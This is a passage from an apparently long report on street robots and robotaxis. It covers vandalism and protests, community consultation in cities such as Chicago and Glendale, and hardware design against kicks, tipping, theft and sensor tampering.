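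The law can also require an attendant for reasons unrelated to vandalism. On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis council voted 7 to 6 to require a human monitor in every driverless taxi, with a driver's licence and immediate access to the steering and brakes. According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*, supporters wanted to protect drivers' livelihoods, while opponents said the council should have waited for a full research report. After the vote, the mayor could still veto the ordinance, which would otherwise take effect in October 2027. A monitor would presumably discourage some attackers, but would also be in the car if a crowd surrounded it.

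### Leaving before a protest

During a protest, removing a robot can make more sense than guarding it. About two months after the K5's launch, people protested against the Israel-Hamas war in the streets above the station. According to West Side Spirit's opinion piece *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start*, a dozen police officers guarded the robot, which stood switched off behind metal barricades. One officer said they were "pretty much guarding it". The K5 was unharmed but did no work, and the officers were unavailable on a day when the city probably needed them elsewhere.

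Waymo suspended service in the protest area of Los Angeles in June 2025 only after protesters had started attacking its cars. Suspending service is cheaper than guarding each car, and it leaves no robotaxis in the area for people to attack or use as a barricade. The operator has to do it early, because a car surrounded by a crowd cannot drive away without endangering someone.

Withdrawing the cars during a protest strands passengers who depend on them, some of whom may be trying to leave the protest, and lets anyone shut down the service by announcing a march. Both problems are smaller if the operator closes only a few blocks for a few hours and picks up passengers at the edge. The operator can plan this for marches with a published route, but for spontaneous ones it needs someone who can close an area within minutes of receiving reports. The same procedure would cover match nights and festivals.

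### People who never ordered anything

Uber Eats customers can choose not to receive their food by robot, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026), but pedestrians cannot opt out of encountering the robots. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard describe bystanders who neither control nor use a robot but may benefit from it indirectly, such as a person walking through a station while a robot cleans it. A passerby gets a cleaner floor from that robot but no benefit from one delivering food to someone else.

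Market research on whether people would use a robot leaves out most of the people who would have to tolerate it. In the summer of 2010, 35 residents of Peccioli, a small medieval town in Italy, agreed to hand their household rubbish to a robot called DustCart (Salvini, Teti and colleagues, 2011). It carried out 382 services and travelled 114.6 km in 47 days of operation. But the streets were too narrow for robots and cars together, even with a lane for the robot, and this caused traffic congestion. The team concluded that willingness to use a robot was no longer an adequate measure of acceptance, since everybody else had to live alongside it.

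People adjust to robots that they did not ask for. In Seoul, pedestrians usually stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept going, a pattern Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". When a person was in the way, the robot honked or played a recorded request to pass, but it went silently around dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a man who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in his phone, but made a silent detour around a barking dog.

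Cheon and Shin's fieldwork is limited because they did not count how many people yielded or refused, and because both districts were government-backed test sites where robots had been running for at least 18 months. The San José students, however, saw much the same thing in another country with another company's robots. People moved around the Kiwibots far more often than the Kiwibots moved around them. The robots stopped and started so unpredictably that pedestrians gave up guessing and changed course, without being honked at.

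A robot designed to honk at people but go around boxes relies on people to move out of its way. This saves time, and the operator's logs will show a smooth trip, but it inconveniences pedestrians, perhaps considerably if they use a wheelchair or are pushing a pram. Josh Robertson, who started Chicago's petition against delivery robots, told reporters that he and his companions "instinctively got out of its way" when one came towards them with its headlights on (CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*). No incident log would have recorded that encounter as a problem. Operators that want to know about such cases should use their robots' cameras to count how often people stop or step off the sidewalk for them.

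In Seoul, people who met the robots every day judged them differently from people who passed them once. Passersby called them cute. Couriers, cleaners and guards used *giteukhada*, a Korean word that a senior might use to praise a child who has run an errand well, because the robots got their work done. Motorcycle couriers did not see the robots as competitors, citing their small wheels and slow speed, but that could change once the robots get faster.

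### What stated attitudes predict

In San José the students also surveyed 82 pedestrians, and more than 90% reacted positively to the idea of delivery robots. Over 80% felt safe or very safe around them, and more than 70% would consider using one. However, Kiwibot helped to organise the study, and many respondents had never seen a delivery robot in person. In longer interviews, 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations raised concerns that the street survey had mostly missed. They asked who could see the camera footage, whether a stopped robot would block disabled people, and what would happen to delivery jobs. Most considered the robots inevitable, which does not mean they wanted them.

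Robots can be attacked regularly even where public attitudes are this favourable, because attacks come from a tiny minority. If 2% of deliveries involve an incident and each delivery passes 50 people, only one passerby in 2,500 has to be hostile. A survey of 82 people has about a 3% chance of including even one such person.

Violent comments online are a poor guide to how people treat robots in the street. In a study published in 2024, researchers analysed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots, collected in November 2022, and 2,067 of the comments beneath them. Of the comments that revealed an attitude to having the robots in the streets, 119 were positive and 35, or about 20%, expressed an intention such as kicking a robot over or ramming it with a car. In the videos, six people deliberately stepped in front of a robot, five chased one, two pretended to kick one and one put a drink can on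 a robot's lid. Passersby helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot got stuck and could not free itself.

These videos make people look kinder than they are. The researchers searched for robots that seemed lost or puzzling, which favours sympathetic clips, and several of the helpers knew they were on camera. Still, one in five people typed threats, and the same share of Ouellette's students would consider aggression for $100. Neither figure is close to the rate at which people actually attack robots.

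Goodwill has a measurable value to the operator. In nine hours of the San José observations, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders rescued them every time. At that rate, a robot working a 12-hour day would need 16 rescues. Newer robots get stuck less often, but each rescue by a stranger still saves the operator a trip, and an operator whose robots annoy the neighbourhood will have to pay for more rescues itself. Rescuers may also put themselves in danger by following a robot into traffic or onto a rail line to free it.

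What attitudes predict best is politics. People who would never touch a robot will sign a petition, answer an alderman's questionnaire or vote.

### Launching without asking

Operators have often deployed robots with permission, but not from anyone who lived on the route. Chicago City Council passed *Ordinance O2022-2365* (2022), on delivery devices, with 48 votes in favour, but Coco did not receive its licence until November 2024 and Serve did not launch until September 2025. Daniel La Spata, alderman of the 1st Ward, told The New York Times, in a story reprinted by The Business Times, that the robots "emerged overnight".

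La Spata then asked residents, through a meeting with both companies and an online survey, whether the companies should expand in his ward. After about 500 responses, nearly 83% strongly disagreed with expansion, and he blocked it, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. The headline overstates the ban, because Coco kept its existing service area in the ward. The survey later passed 750 responses, with nearly 84% strongly opposed (CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*).

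People chose whether to answer, so the 84% does not describe the ward as a whole. It represents 630 of 750 respondents, a little over 1% of the roughly 50,000 residents in a Chicago ward. Those 630 cared enough to respond, however, and La Spata heard from far fewer people who wanted more robots. The petition, which asked the city to pause the programme until it had completed a safety assessment and set clear rules, shows similarly strong feeling over a wider area. It grew from about 800 signatures in autumn 2025 to more than 4,000 by the end of March 2026. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts, so opponents can stop it by preventing a vote on extending it.

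San Diego had even less say. California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's service there despite a formal protest by the local transit agency, and Waymo launched in September 2026. In a resolution that month, the city council asked the state for more local control, urged robotaxi companies to stay out of bike lanes, and called for a ban at the airport. Waymo's local policy manager called the resolution premature and said the company had already trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders (KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026)). Waymo had consulted the emergency services through that training, but the councillors and drivers who complained had wanted a say in whether and how the service would run.

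No law in Glendale prohibited delivery robots, and Serve began without an agreement with the city. Councilmember Dan Brotman told LAist that the company "never reached out and talked to us". Serve says it works with cities before launching, but it acknowledged Glendale's leaders were caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. One council member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking a wheelchair ramp (Restaurant Business). Ardy Kassakhian, who later became mayor, persuaded the council to vote 3 to 2 to have staff return with a proposed moratorium.

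The moratorium never came into force. In July 2026 the council voted 3 to 2 for a regulated pilot instead, and in September it approved a one-year programme under agreements that can be cancelled on 30 days' notice. Staff had surveyed 38 businesses, and the 13 restaurants already using the robots gave them 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Launching first worked fairly well for Serve. By the time the council decided, the company had made thousands of deliveries, and local restaurants stood to lose a service they used.

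Launching without asking the public first can backfire, as it did in Chicago. Glendale may be another example in a year, since its agreements are easy to cancel and two of the five council members voted against them. An operator that launches first also misses the chance to learn about the broken ramp or the school gate from the people who use them. Nobody seems to have compared attack rates in neighbourhoods that were and weren't consulted, so it is unclear whether asking first reduces vandalism.

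Los Angeles took a more orderly approach, issuing rules in 2021 and adopting an ordinance in 2023 for a permit programme covering insurance, speed, hours, fleet size and data sharing. Serve's fleet then grew from two neighbourhoods in 2023 to 500 robots in 40 neighbourhoods (Fisher (2026), *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*). In September 2025, Eunisses Hernandez introduced a motion stating that the city had not reassessed the programme since adopting it. The motion directed the transport department to review permits, deployment and enforcement, to consider per-trip fees, and to report on whether the city could use the robots' data (Los Angeles City Council (2025)). Even cities that set rules first need to schedule a review of them.

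Carolyn Marvin was arrested in Philadelphia after blocking a delivery robot, which shows what happens when a pedestrian has no other place to object. She plans to contest the charge as a violation of her right to protest, and told Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, that she is careful never to block people on foot. She calls public opinion "divided" because some passersby think she is being unfair to customers who paid for a delivery. Pennsylvania requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians, and operators who break its rules for the robots face fines of $25 to $1,000. But because Marvin is charged with disorderly conduct, her case may never settle whether a pedestrian has to let a robot pass. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, asks who is responsible for giving privately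 owned robots room on a public sidewalk. If the police are responsible, the operator is using a public service to keep its deliveries on time.

### What the companies offer in return

Some of the companies' arguments are good. Coco's robots scan the pavement as they travel, and the company shares the data with an app that helps visually impaired people avoid obstacles. This benefits people who never order food, which most delivery services don't do. The benefit would be easier to credit if Coco also published how often its own robots obstruct people. Robotics companies also told The New York Times, in a story reprinted by The Business Times, that they had worked with local officials and with pedestrian, cycling and disability groups to prepare their launches. The accounts from Glendale and Chicago suggest that the companies did not always consult the people who held the votes.

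Serve says that 90% of its business partners in Glendale are small independent shops, and that its 20,000 deliveries replaced 20,000 car trips. The second claim holds only if every order would otherwise have come by car. Some customers would have walked, and some couriers ride bicycles, as several people interviewed in San José pointed out. Coco told Culver City's council that it makes no sense to move a one-pound burrito less than a mile in a two-ton car. The council approved a one-year pilot under service agreements in August 2026 (Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026)).

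The promise of local jobs is weaker. At Coco's ratio of one engineering job for every ten robots, the 60 robots that Glendale permits would support six jobs, and the company would not have to put any of them there. A city that wants jobs could ask the operator to hire its minders and repair crews locally, and to offer those jobs to couriers first.

### A staged plan

The steps below combine what worked in these cities with fixes for what didn't. The numbers are examples, and each city should set its own.

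1. **Consult before applying for a permit.** The operator walks the proposed routes with disability groups, couriers, shopkeepers and the local council member, and drops or changes the streets that they identify as dangerous. The city polls a random sample of residents along the routes, because a survey that anyone may answer mostly measures who is angry. A random sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Both sides also settle what the cameras may record. San José banned all recording during its pilot, though interviewees who worried about cameras were probably unaware of the ban. A complete ban also destroys the evidence of an attack, so a compromise would be to keep footage only for a few minutes unless someone touches the robot.

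2. **Run an attended pilot.** A small fleet, perhaps ten robots, works fixed routes by day with visible minders who can answer questions. After a few weeks the operator leaves some days unattended, on an alternating schedule, and compares the results.

3. **Publish the incident data every month.** The report gives deliveries, miles, hostile incidents, collisions, blocked ramps and complaints, street by street. It counts the incidents that staff resolved as well as those that stopped a delivery. To avoid encouraging imitators, it leaves out videos of attacks.

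4. **Name a contact.** Each robot carries the phone number of a person who can move it, and the city's own reporting line passes complaints to the same person. Los Angeles connects its robots to the 311 service that handles other complaints, and Bartrosouf wanted the same for Glendale's app. The agreement sets a deadline for removing a broken robot, which was Councilmember Elen Asatryan's main request in Glendale.

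5. **Expand or withdraw at thresholds fixed in advance.** Chicago's transport department said that its pilot would assess whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Nobody can pass or fail such a test, because any number of inconvenienced pedestrians is either too many or acceptable depending on who is counting. The table gives three thresholds that both sides could check after each quarter, alongside the pass marks for withstanding attack. A fleet that meets every condition in the middle column may double. One that meets any condition in the last column leaves the affected streets within 30 days, and anything in between means staying at the same size for another quarter.

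| Measure, per quarter | Expand if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| Residents on the route who support the service, in a random sample of 400 | Above 55% | Below 45% |
| Complaints that a person answers within a day | At least 95% | Below 80% |
| Ramps or crossings that a stopped robot blocks for over 15 minutes | None | Three or more |

The gap between 45% and 55% allows for the poll's margin of error, so chance alone should rarely decide whether a fleet doubles or leaves. The operator will want a higher threshold for withdrawal and opponents a lower one, and it is much easier for them to agree on a number before they see the results.

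## Building a body that survives kicks, tipping and theft

Even on well-chosen streets, somebody will eventually kick the robot, tip it over or try to steal the food. How the robot is built determines whether the operator then pays for a cleaning or a replacement. Protection adds weight and cost, and some of it makes the robot look more threatening. Manufacturers publish few of the relevant dimensions, so the calculations here use an invented but plausible delivery robot that weighs 35 kg and has wheels half a metre apart.

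### The shell

Engineers grade an enclosure's resistance to blows with the IK code, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines in its standard 62262. The scale in IEC's *Degrees of protection provided by enclosures for electrical equipment* (2021) runs from IK00, meaning no protection, to IK11. Each grade corresponds to the energy of a blow, with IK08 at 5 joules, IK09 at 10, IK10 at 20 and IK11 at 50, according to the table in BSI's *IEC Committee Draft (CD)* (2020), which the British standards body circulated for comment. An IK10 blow has the energy of a 5 kg weight falling 40 cm, according to the touchscreen maker Interelectronix.

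Vandals can easily exceed the 20 J of an IK10 impact. A 500 g stone thrown at 15 metres per second carries about 56 J. Men in Sacramento slammed a robot onto the pavement, which is a much harder impact. A 35 kg robot that falls one metre lands with 343 J, or 17 times the IK10 energy. A kick usually does less damage than a hard impact of the same energy, because a shoe is soft and the robot moves away from it.

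A robot with an IK10 body may also have a much weaker camera window, and IEC advises asking the manufacturer which parts of the equipment the grade applies to. For products whose own standard sets no pass mark, the BSI draft proposed a default: the blow must not cause damage likely to impair the enclosure's protection against dust and water. A badly dented shell could therefore pass. A few hammer blows in a laboratory also don't reproduce months of kicks to the same corner, a screwdriver levering at a seam, spray paint, fire or a steady load. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that somebody sat on a delivery robot in Philadelphia in March 2026, and an 80 kg person puts about 785 newtons on the lid.

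Plastic panels that flex and spring back are a better choice than steel for most delivery robots. A 3 mm shell of polycarbonate, the tough plastic in riot shields, would weigh about 5 kg on a robot this size. A 2 mm steel shell would weigh about 22 kg, raising the robot's total weight from 35 kg to 52 kg, so it would hit a pedestrian with about 50% more energy at the same speed. Steel also blocks radio signals. Separate corner panels let a crew replace one without replacing the whole shell.

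A washable surface matters more than a strong one for dealing with graffiti. Serve's chief executive told Semafor that cleaners remove graffiti from its robots at night "unless it looks cool".

### Dust, water and beer

The IP code, from the standard IEC 60529, grades how well an enclosure keeps out solid objects and liquids. The first digit, from 0 to 6, covers solid objects, with 6 meaning that no dust gets in. The second, from 0 to 9, covers liquids, up to hot, high-pressure water jets, according to B&H's *IP Ratings Guide*. Laboratories check the grades with probes, dust chambers and spray nozzles, according to a summary of IEC's *Degrees of protection provided by enclosures (IP Code)*.

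A robot that works in the rain already needs protection against water. Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* advertises robots that withstand heavy rain and temperatures from -4°F to 113°F, although "heavy rain proof" is a looser claim than an IP grade. Rainproofing will also keep out most of a poured drink, such as the liquid a man in Hollister tipped over a survey robot. But IP tests use clean water and dust, so they don't show whether a latch still works after beer has dried in it, or whether a camera still gives a usable image when smeared with barbecue sauce.

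Chicago's records include a Coco robot that ended up in a canal. Making a whole robot watertight is hard to justify, because immersion is so rare and a crew has to retrieve the robot anyway. Making only the battery compartment watertight is cheaper, and it protects the part that is most dangerous when wet.

### Wheels and stance

A person who pushes a robot sideways makes it pivot on the far pair of wheels. The push works through its height above the ground, here 0.5 m. The robot's weight resists through the half-track, which is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the far wheels, here 0.25 m. The robot starts to tip when the two turning effects are equal:

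Force to tip = 35 × 9.81 × 0.25 / 0.5 ≈ 172 N

That is about the effort of holding up a 17.5 kg suitcase, and most adults can manage it. To finish the job, the attacker has to keep pushing until the centre of mass, which starts 0.25 m above the ground, is directly over the far wheels:

Energy to topple = 35 × 9.81 × (√(0.25² + 0.25²) − 0.25) ≈ 36 J

Past that point the robot falls by itself. If its side is flat and level with its wheels, it lands with roughly the same 36 J, almost twice the energy of an IK10 blow, though the impact is spread along the whole side.

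A two-handed shove easily supplies the energy to tip the robot. A kick is so brief that it must deliver all the momentum needed to carry the robot past its balance point at once. If the robot's mass fills a square half a metre on each side, a kick at lid height must deliver about 41 newton-seconds. That would be a hard kick, equivalent to a 4 kg lower leg stopping dead from 10 metres per second. The Philadelphia robot fell only at the second kick, although its dimensions may differ from those in this example.

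| Design | Width between wheels | Force to start tipping | Energy to topple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 m | 172 N | 36 J |
| Each wheel 5 cm further out | 0.60 m | 206 N | 48 J |
| Centre of mass 10 cm lower | 0.50 m | 172 N | 49 J |
| Both changes | 0.60 m | 206 N | 64 J |
| 10 kg heavier, same shape | 0.50 m | 221 N | 46 J |

Lowering the centre of mass means an attacker has to tilt the robot much further before it falls, although the force needed to start it tipping stays the same. The centre of mass is hard to lower, because moving a 7 kg battery down by 20 cm lowers it by only 4 cm, and the food has to sit above the machinery.

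A wider track improves both numbers but leaves less room for other people. On a sidewalk 1.5 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide leaves 0.9 m, which is about the least that a wheelchair user needs. A wider robot would be an obstruction and give people a fair reason to push it.

Extra weight also helps a robot resist kicks, tipping and theft, but it makes collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, lists the robot's weight among the things Serve's engineers control to reduce harm in a collision. Weight matters more at higher speeds, and Coco's co-founder Zach Rash told Asplund, in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, that the company's vehicles can reach about 15 miles per hour. A 35 kg robot has nearly 790 J of kinetic energy at that speed, 20 times as much as at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second.

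All of this assumes that the tyres grip. If the friction coefficient between tyre and pavement is below 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, the example robot slides sideways instead of tipping. Rubber on dry concrete usually has a higher coefficient, so the robot tips, but on a wet sidewalk it may only skid. The wider track raises the threshold to 0.6. Sliding is better than tipping unless the robot is next to the kerb.

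Vandals also target tyres. A man accused of slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos in San Francisco allegedly did it over three days while the cars' cameras filmed him, according to OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024). The recordings helped prosecutors but did not prevent the damage. A sidewalk robot can use solid tyres, which cannot deflate but give its cargo a rougher ride. Cars need air in their tyres at road speed, but run-flat tyres with stiffened sides would let a slashed robotaxi drive slowly to a depot.

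### Getting back up

Jag Gonzalez found a delivery robot face down in downtown Los Angeles, able to do most things "except stand up", according to The Business Times. He set it back on its wheels, and three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. Serve says its robots can handle being kicked over, which means they survive the fall but still need someone to lift them.

Self-righting takes little energy. Raising the example robot from its side needs the same 36 J as toppling it, which a motor can deliver in two seconds at an average of 18 watts. But the motor has to produce about 86 newton-metres of torque at the start, through an arm that folds out of the side or a lid strong enough to push against the pavement, and this mechanism adds weight and takes up cargo space. The arm might also hit whoever had just pushed the robot over, or someone bending down to help,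 so it could move only when the sensors showed that nobody was in reach. A domed roof is simpler, since a robot that can't rest upside down has fewer positions to recover from, but it leaves less usable space for wide, flat cargo such as pizza boxes.

Whether a self-righting mechanism is worthwhile depends on whether people nearby will stand the robot up. In San José, bystanders did so for all three of the robots that tipped over during the students' observations. If the mechanism added $400 to the cost of a robot and each fall where nobody helped cost $30 in staff time, it would pay for itself after about 13 such falls. A robot in a quiet suburb might never have that many, while one working late at night downtown could have them within months. The meal has usually spilled by the time the robot rights itself, so the mechanism saves the retrieval trip but not the delivery.

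Good handles are cheaper. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires machines that people move by hand to be easy to move or equipped for safe lifting. A handle near the top edge lets one person tilt a fallen robot upright with the same 172 N that knocked it down.

### Sensors

In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo car in East Hollywood and pulled pieces off its roof lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to help the car map its surroundings and navigate. Video showed him tugging at a wiper on the apparently shattered windscreen while other drivers steered around the stopped car, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*. Police arrested him on suspicion of vandalism.

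The San Francisco District Attorney accuses another man of earlier attacks on roof sensors. He allegedly dived onto a Waymo's hood on July 4, 2025 and put a cone over its sensor dome, then damaged the top sensor and wiper of a different car on July 29. Mounting lidar on the roof gives it the best view but also makes it the easiest sensor for an attacker to recognise.

The usual defence is redundant sensors. Serve's robots combine lidar, cameras, GPS and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and tilt, and Streeter describes their coverage as overlapping and independent. Redundancy calculations normally assume that failures are independent, so two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 hours should fail in the same hour only about once in a million hours. But a vandal can cover both with one blanket. Against deliberate attack, it matters more that the sensors are far apart, sit behind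 separate windows and can each detect an obstacle in front of the wheels. GPS and the inertial unit can't detect obstacles, but the operator can still use them to see where the robot is and whether it is lying on its side.

Extra sensors add to a robot's price and can also make the public less comfortable with it. Kiwibot's chief executive removed bulky lidar sensors because he thought they made the robots look like threatening "super robots", according to Warehouse Automation's *Who Comes to the Rescue of Stranded Robots?*. Cameras are smaller, but they record faces. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* reported that Serve gave the Los Angeles police video from at least one of its robots as evidence in a criminal case. Removing lidar to make a robot look friendlier therefore makes it depend more on cameras, which many residents object to.

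A covered sensor can be more dangerous than a dead one. A dead camera sends nothing, and the software notices at once. A smeared one keeps sending pictures, in which a pedestrian may be only a blur. The robot can catch this in several ways:

- Comparing sensors that cover the same area. If the lidar detects a wall two metres ahead and the camera shows an even grey, one of them is wrong.
- Checking for things that should always be in view, such as the pavement in front of the wheels or the edge of the robot's own body.
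- Measuring sharpness and brightness, which drop suddenly when somebody covers a lens and gradually when dirt builds up.
- Matching the loss to a knock. Streeter says that a Serve robot which detects an impact immediately alerts a remote supervisor, who may pass the case to a team that can send someone to collect it.

Each check will raise false alarms, since rain, low sun or a curious child's hand can briefly blind a camera. A sensible rule is for the robot to slow down immediately but wait a few seconds before calling for help.

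### Stopping or limping home

When the robot detects that a sensor is blind, it can stop where it is or continue with the sensors that still work. Stopping is the safe default on an empty sidewalk, but doing so on a crossing or a wheelchair ramp puts other people in danger. It also rewards the vandal by letting them disable the whole robot with a sticker.

A damaged robot can keep moving only if it can stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. That distance is the reaction time multiplied by the speed, plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Streeter says that Serve's robots brake at about 0.5 g, or 4.9 metres per second squared, like the pedestrians and cyclists around them. At that deceleration, and with a reaction time of half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs about 1 m to stop. At half that speed it needs 0.43 m, so a short-range sensor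 in the bumper could be enough to get it off the crossing and possibly home.

Under the same assumptions, a car needs about 18 m to stop from 25 miles per hour, but only 1.6 m from 5 miles per hour. A damaged robotaxi could therefore creep to the kerb on short-range sensors, although other drivers would not expect a car to go that slowly on Sunset Boulevard. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* describes this compromise, in which a car with a hardware or connectivity problem rapidly flashes its hazard lights and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place.

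None of this would have moved the Waymo in East Hollywood while the man was on its roof, because even an undamaged car has to stay still with a person on it. Redundant sensors would have mattered only after he climbed down, when the car was still in the middle of a busy intersection.

### The cargo lock

Rash expects food left unprotected on a city kerb to be stolen "in a second". His robots wait about three minutes on average for the customer to come out, and the slowest tenth of customers may take 10 or 15 minutes, so much of a robot's exposure to thieves comes while it is standing still. Delivery robots normally keep the compartment locked until they arrive. The Coco 1 then unlocks its box for the customer, according to New Atlas.

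No affordable latch will withstand a crowbar. Someone who pushes with 300 N on the end of a half-metre bar, with the pivot 2 cm from the lid, applies 300 × 0.5 / 0.02, or 7,500 N, to the latch, which is about the weight of a small car. Setting the lid flush inside an overlapping rim is better because it leaves no gap for the bar. The lock then only has to stop people who try the lid on impulse, who are presumably the majority.

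Even a modest lock pays for itself. Coco's Daniel Singer gives the example of a $50 order that earns the company $1, so one refund wipes out the profit on 50 deliveries. If someone tries the lid on one delivery in 1,000 and the lock always holds, it saves an average of 5 cents per delivery. A $100 lock would cover its cost after 2,000 deliveries, or 100 days at 20 a day. Staff also need a mechanical key to retrieve the order if the battery dies.

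Two people can lift a 35 kg robot into a van, however secure its lid is. Starship's robots had nine cameras and tracking "to within an inch" by 2018, according to Supermarket News' *People Are Kicking Food Delivery Robots* (2018). A metal van can block the tracking signal, so a second tracker with its own small battery, hidden away from the main antenna, is a cheap addition. It can report the robot's location again when the thief opens the van doors.

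### The battery

Arson is rare, but it is the attack most likely to hurt bystanders. It is also expensive. Analysts quoted by Mathews estimate that a Waymo like those burned in Los Angeles costs $150,000 to $200,000, including the sensors. A delivery robot's battery probably holds one or two kilowatt-hours, compared with about 90 in one of Waymo's Jaguars, so its fire would be much smaller, but it might start in a shop doorway.

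Designers can't stop someone from setting fire to a robot with petrol, but they can delay the battery catching fire. They can put the cells in a metal case low in the chassis, which also lowers the centre of mass. Inside the case, they can place barriers between groups of cells, and they can point the vents at the ground. Serve says its battery and electrical system has several layers of protection but gives no details. In robotaxis, laminated side windows tend to stay in their frames when they crack, so they keep a firework out for longer, but they also make it harder for a passenger to break out if the doors fail.

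The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires mobile machines to have battery housings that prevent electrolyte from spraying on the operator if the machine tips over. It also requires an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery and, if the machine is big enough, a built-in fire extinguisher or space for one. Because vandals could also reach the disconnect, a reasonable compromise is to put it behind a panel that opens with a common tool and to tell the fire service where it is. Serve publishes a plan for first responders that could include this information.

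The same problem is worse with the emergency stop, because any passerby on a sidewalk can use it to disable the robot. The regulation requires most machines to have a stop device that people can see and reach quickly. Releasing the device may permit a restart but must not cause one. A manufacturer may leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. A manufacturer could plausibly argue this for a slow robot that already stops when somebody steps in front of it.

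### The radio link

Vandals can cut a robot off from the person supervising it by snapping off its antenna or running a jammer. A plastic shell can keep the antenna out of reach, but steel armour blocks the signal, so the antenna has to sit outside, where anyone can break it. Two modems on different phone networks cope with ordinary dead spots, but not with a jammer that covers both networks.

What a robot does after losing its network connection is partly a legal question. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a lost connection must not create a hazard, and autonomous mobile machinery must not be able to operate if its remote supervision is inactive. Read strictly, this requires a robot in Europe to stop soon after somebody cuts the link. Tesla's cars, by contrast, try to find a safe place to pull over. A robot with no link should at least be able to get off a road crossing using its own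 sensors, and manufacturers should agree with regulators in advance whether that counts as operating.

### Armour or spare parts

Few published accounts describe a company changing its hardware because of vandalism. The clearest is of Avride redesigning the flag poles that people kept bending. Serve's chief executive told The Business Times that vandalism and public acceptance were "very top of mind" when the company designed its robots, but the result he described was a harmless appearance, with round white eyes and a human name on the side. In 2018 Starship's Ahti Heinla said that when people kick its robots, "our robot just drives on". These are company statements without repair data, so they don't show how many kicks a robot survives.

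An operator can calculate whether armour is worth buying. Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries a day, 1% of deliveries lead to an incident, and one incident in ten needs a $300 repair. Repairs then cost an average of $6 a day. A $600 armour kit that halves this cost saves $3 a day and pays for itself in 200 days. At an incident rate of 0.1%, it would take five and a half years, which is probably longer than the robot will last. Most operators should therefore armour only the parts that are dangerous or very expensive to lose, such as the battery, and make everything else quick to replace.

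A plug-in camera module, a lid on two pins and a flag pole that bends at a spring all cost little, and staff can replace them on the street. The Machinery Regulation requires parts of automated machines that need frequent changing to be easy and safe to remove and replace. But quick release also lets a thief unplug a camera as fast as a mechanic can. Unusual screw heads help, and a module that works only with its own robot is worth little to anyone else.

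The balance is different for robotaxis. In January 2025 a group in the Beverly Grove area of Los Angeles tore off a Waymo's front passenger door, shattered its windscreen and windows and flattened at least one tyre (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The car was unoccupied, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*. A taxi armoured against such an attack would be more like a security van, but swappable parts can still get a car with a broken mirror or wiper back into service the same day.

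### What the rules demand

The Machinery Regulation goes furthest of the current rules on hostile behaviour. It requires manufacturers to design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the attacks of 2026, a manufacturer could hardly call a kick unpredictable, although a lawyer might argue that kicking a robot isn't using it. That argument doesn't affect the rules for control systems, which must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation" where the circumstances and risks call for it. The machine must also collect evidence of any interference with its safety-critical software and keep a log of interventions for five years.

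The regulation protects people, not the robot, so a robot that shuts down at the first kick may comply but be useless to its operator. The regulation also excludes machines built specially for police use and road vehicles approved under the EU's separate rules for cars, such as robotaxis.

The international standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting final approval in mid-2026. The draft replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has headings in its general requirements for battery hazards, mechanical stability, instability in a collision and durability, but none for vandalism or tampering. According to its summary, it also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, which leaves a gap for robots that cross streets. ISO's accompanying test methods do include impact endurance, sealing and static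 stability, so a buyer could ask for those results, though nobody designed the tests with vandals in mind.

In North America the closest equivalent is UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), or UL 3300. It covers indoor and outdoor commercial service robots, including those that hand food to customers, but not those that carry passengers. When UL (2020) announced the first version, it said the evaluation covered "external manipulation" as well as fire and shock hazards. That could include strangers pushing or prying at the robot, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer exactly what the laboratory did under that heading.

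## Moving when people block the way

A robot may not injure someone who blocks its way, even to protect itself. Its planner, the software that chooses where and how fast it moves, can instead have it keep away from people who are likely to cause trouble, go around them, back off or wait. Some researchers have also let a vehicle threaten people slightly, so that they sometimes give way. Which of these works depends mainly on whether the person wants to get past the robot or stop it.

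### Leaving before the abuse starts

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed 185 interactions between children and a robot in an Osaka shopping mall, of which 19 turned abusive. They fitted a formula to these cases that gives the chance of abuse:

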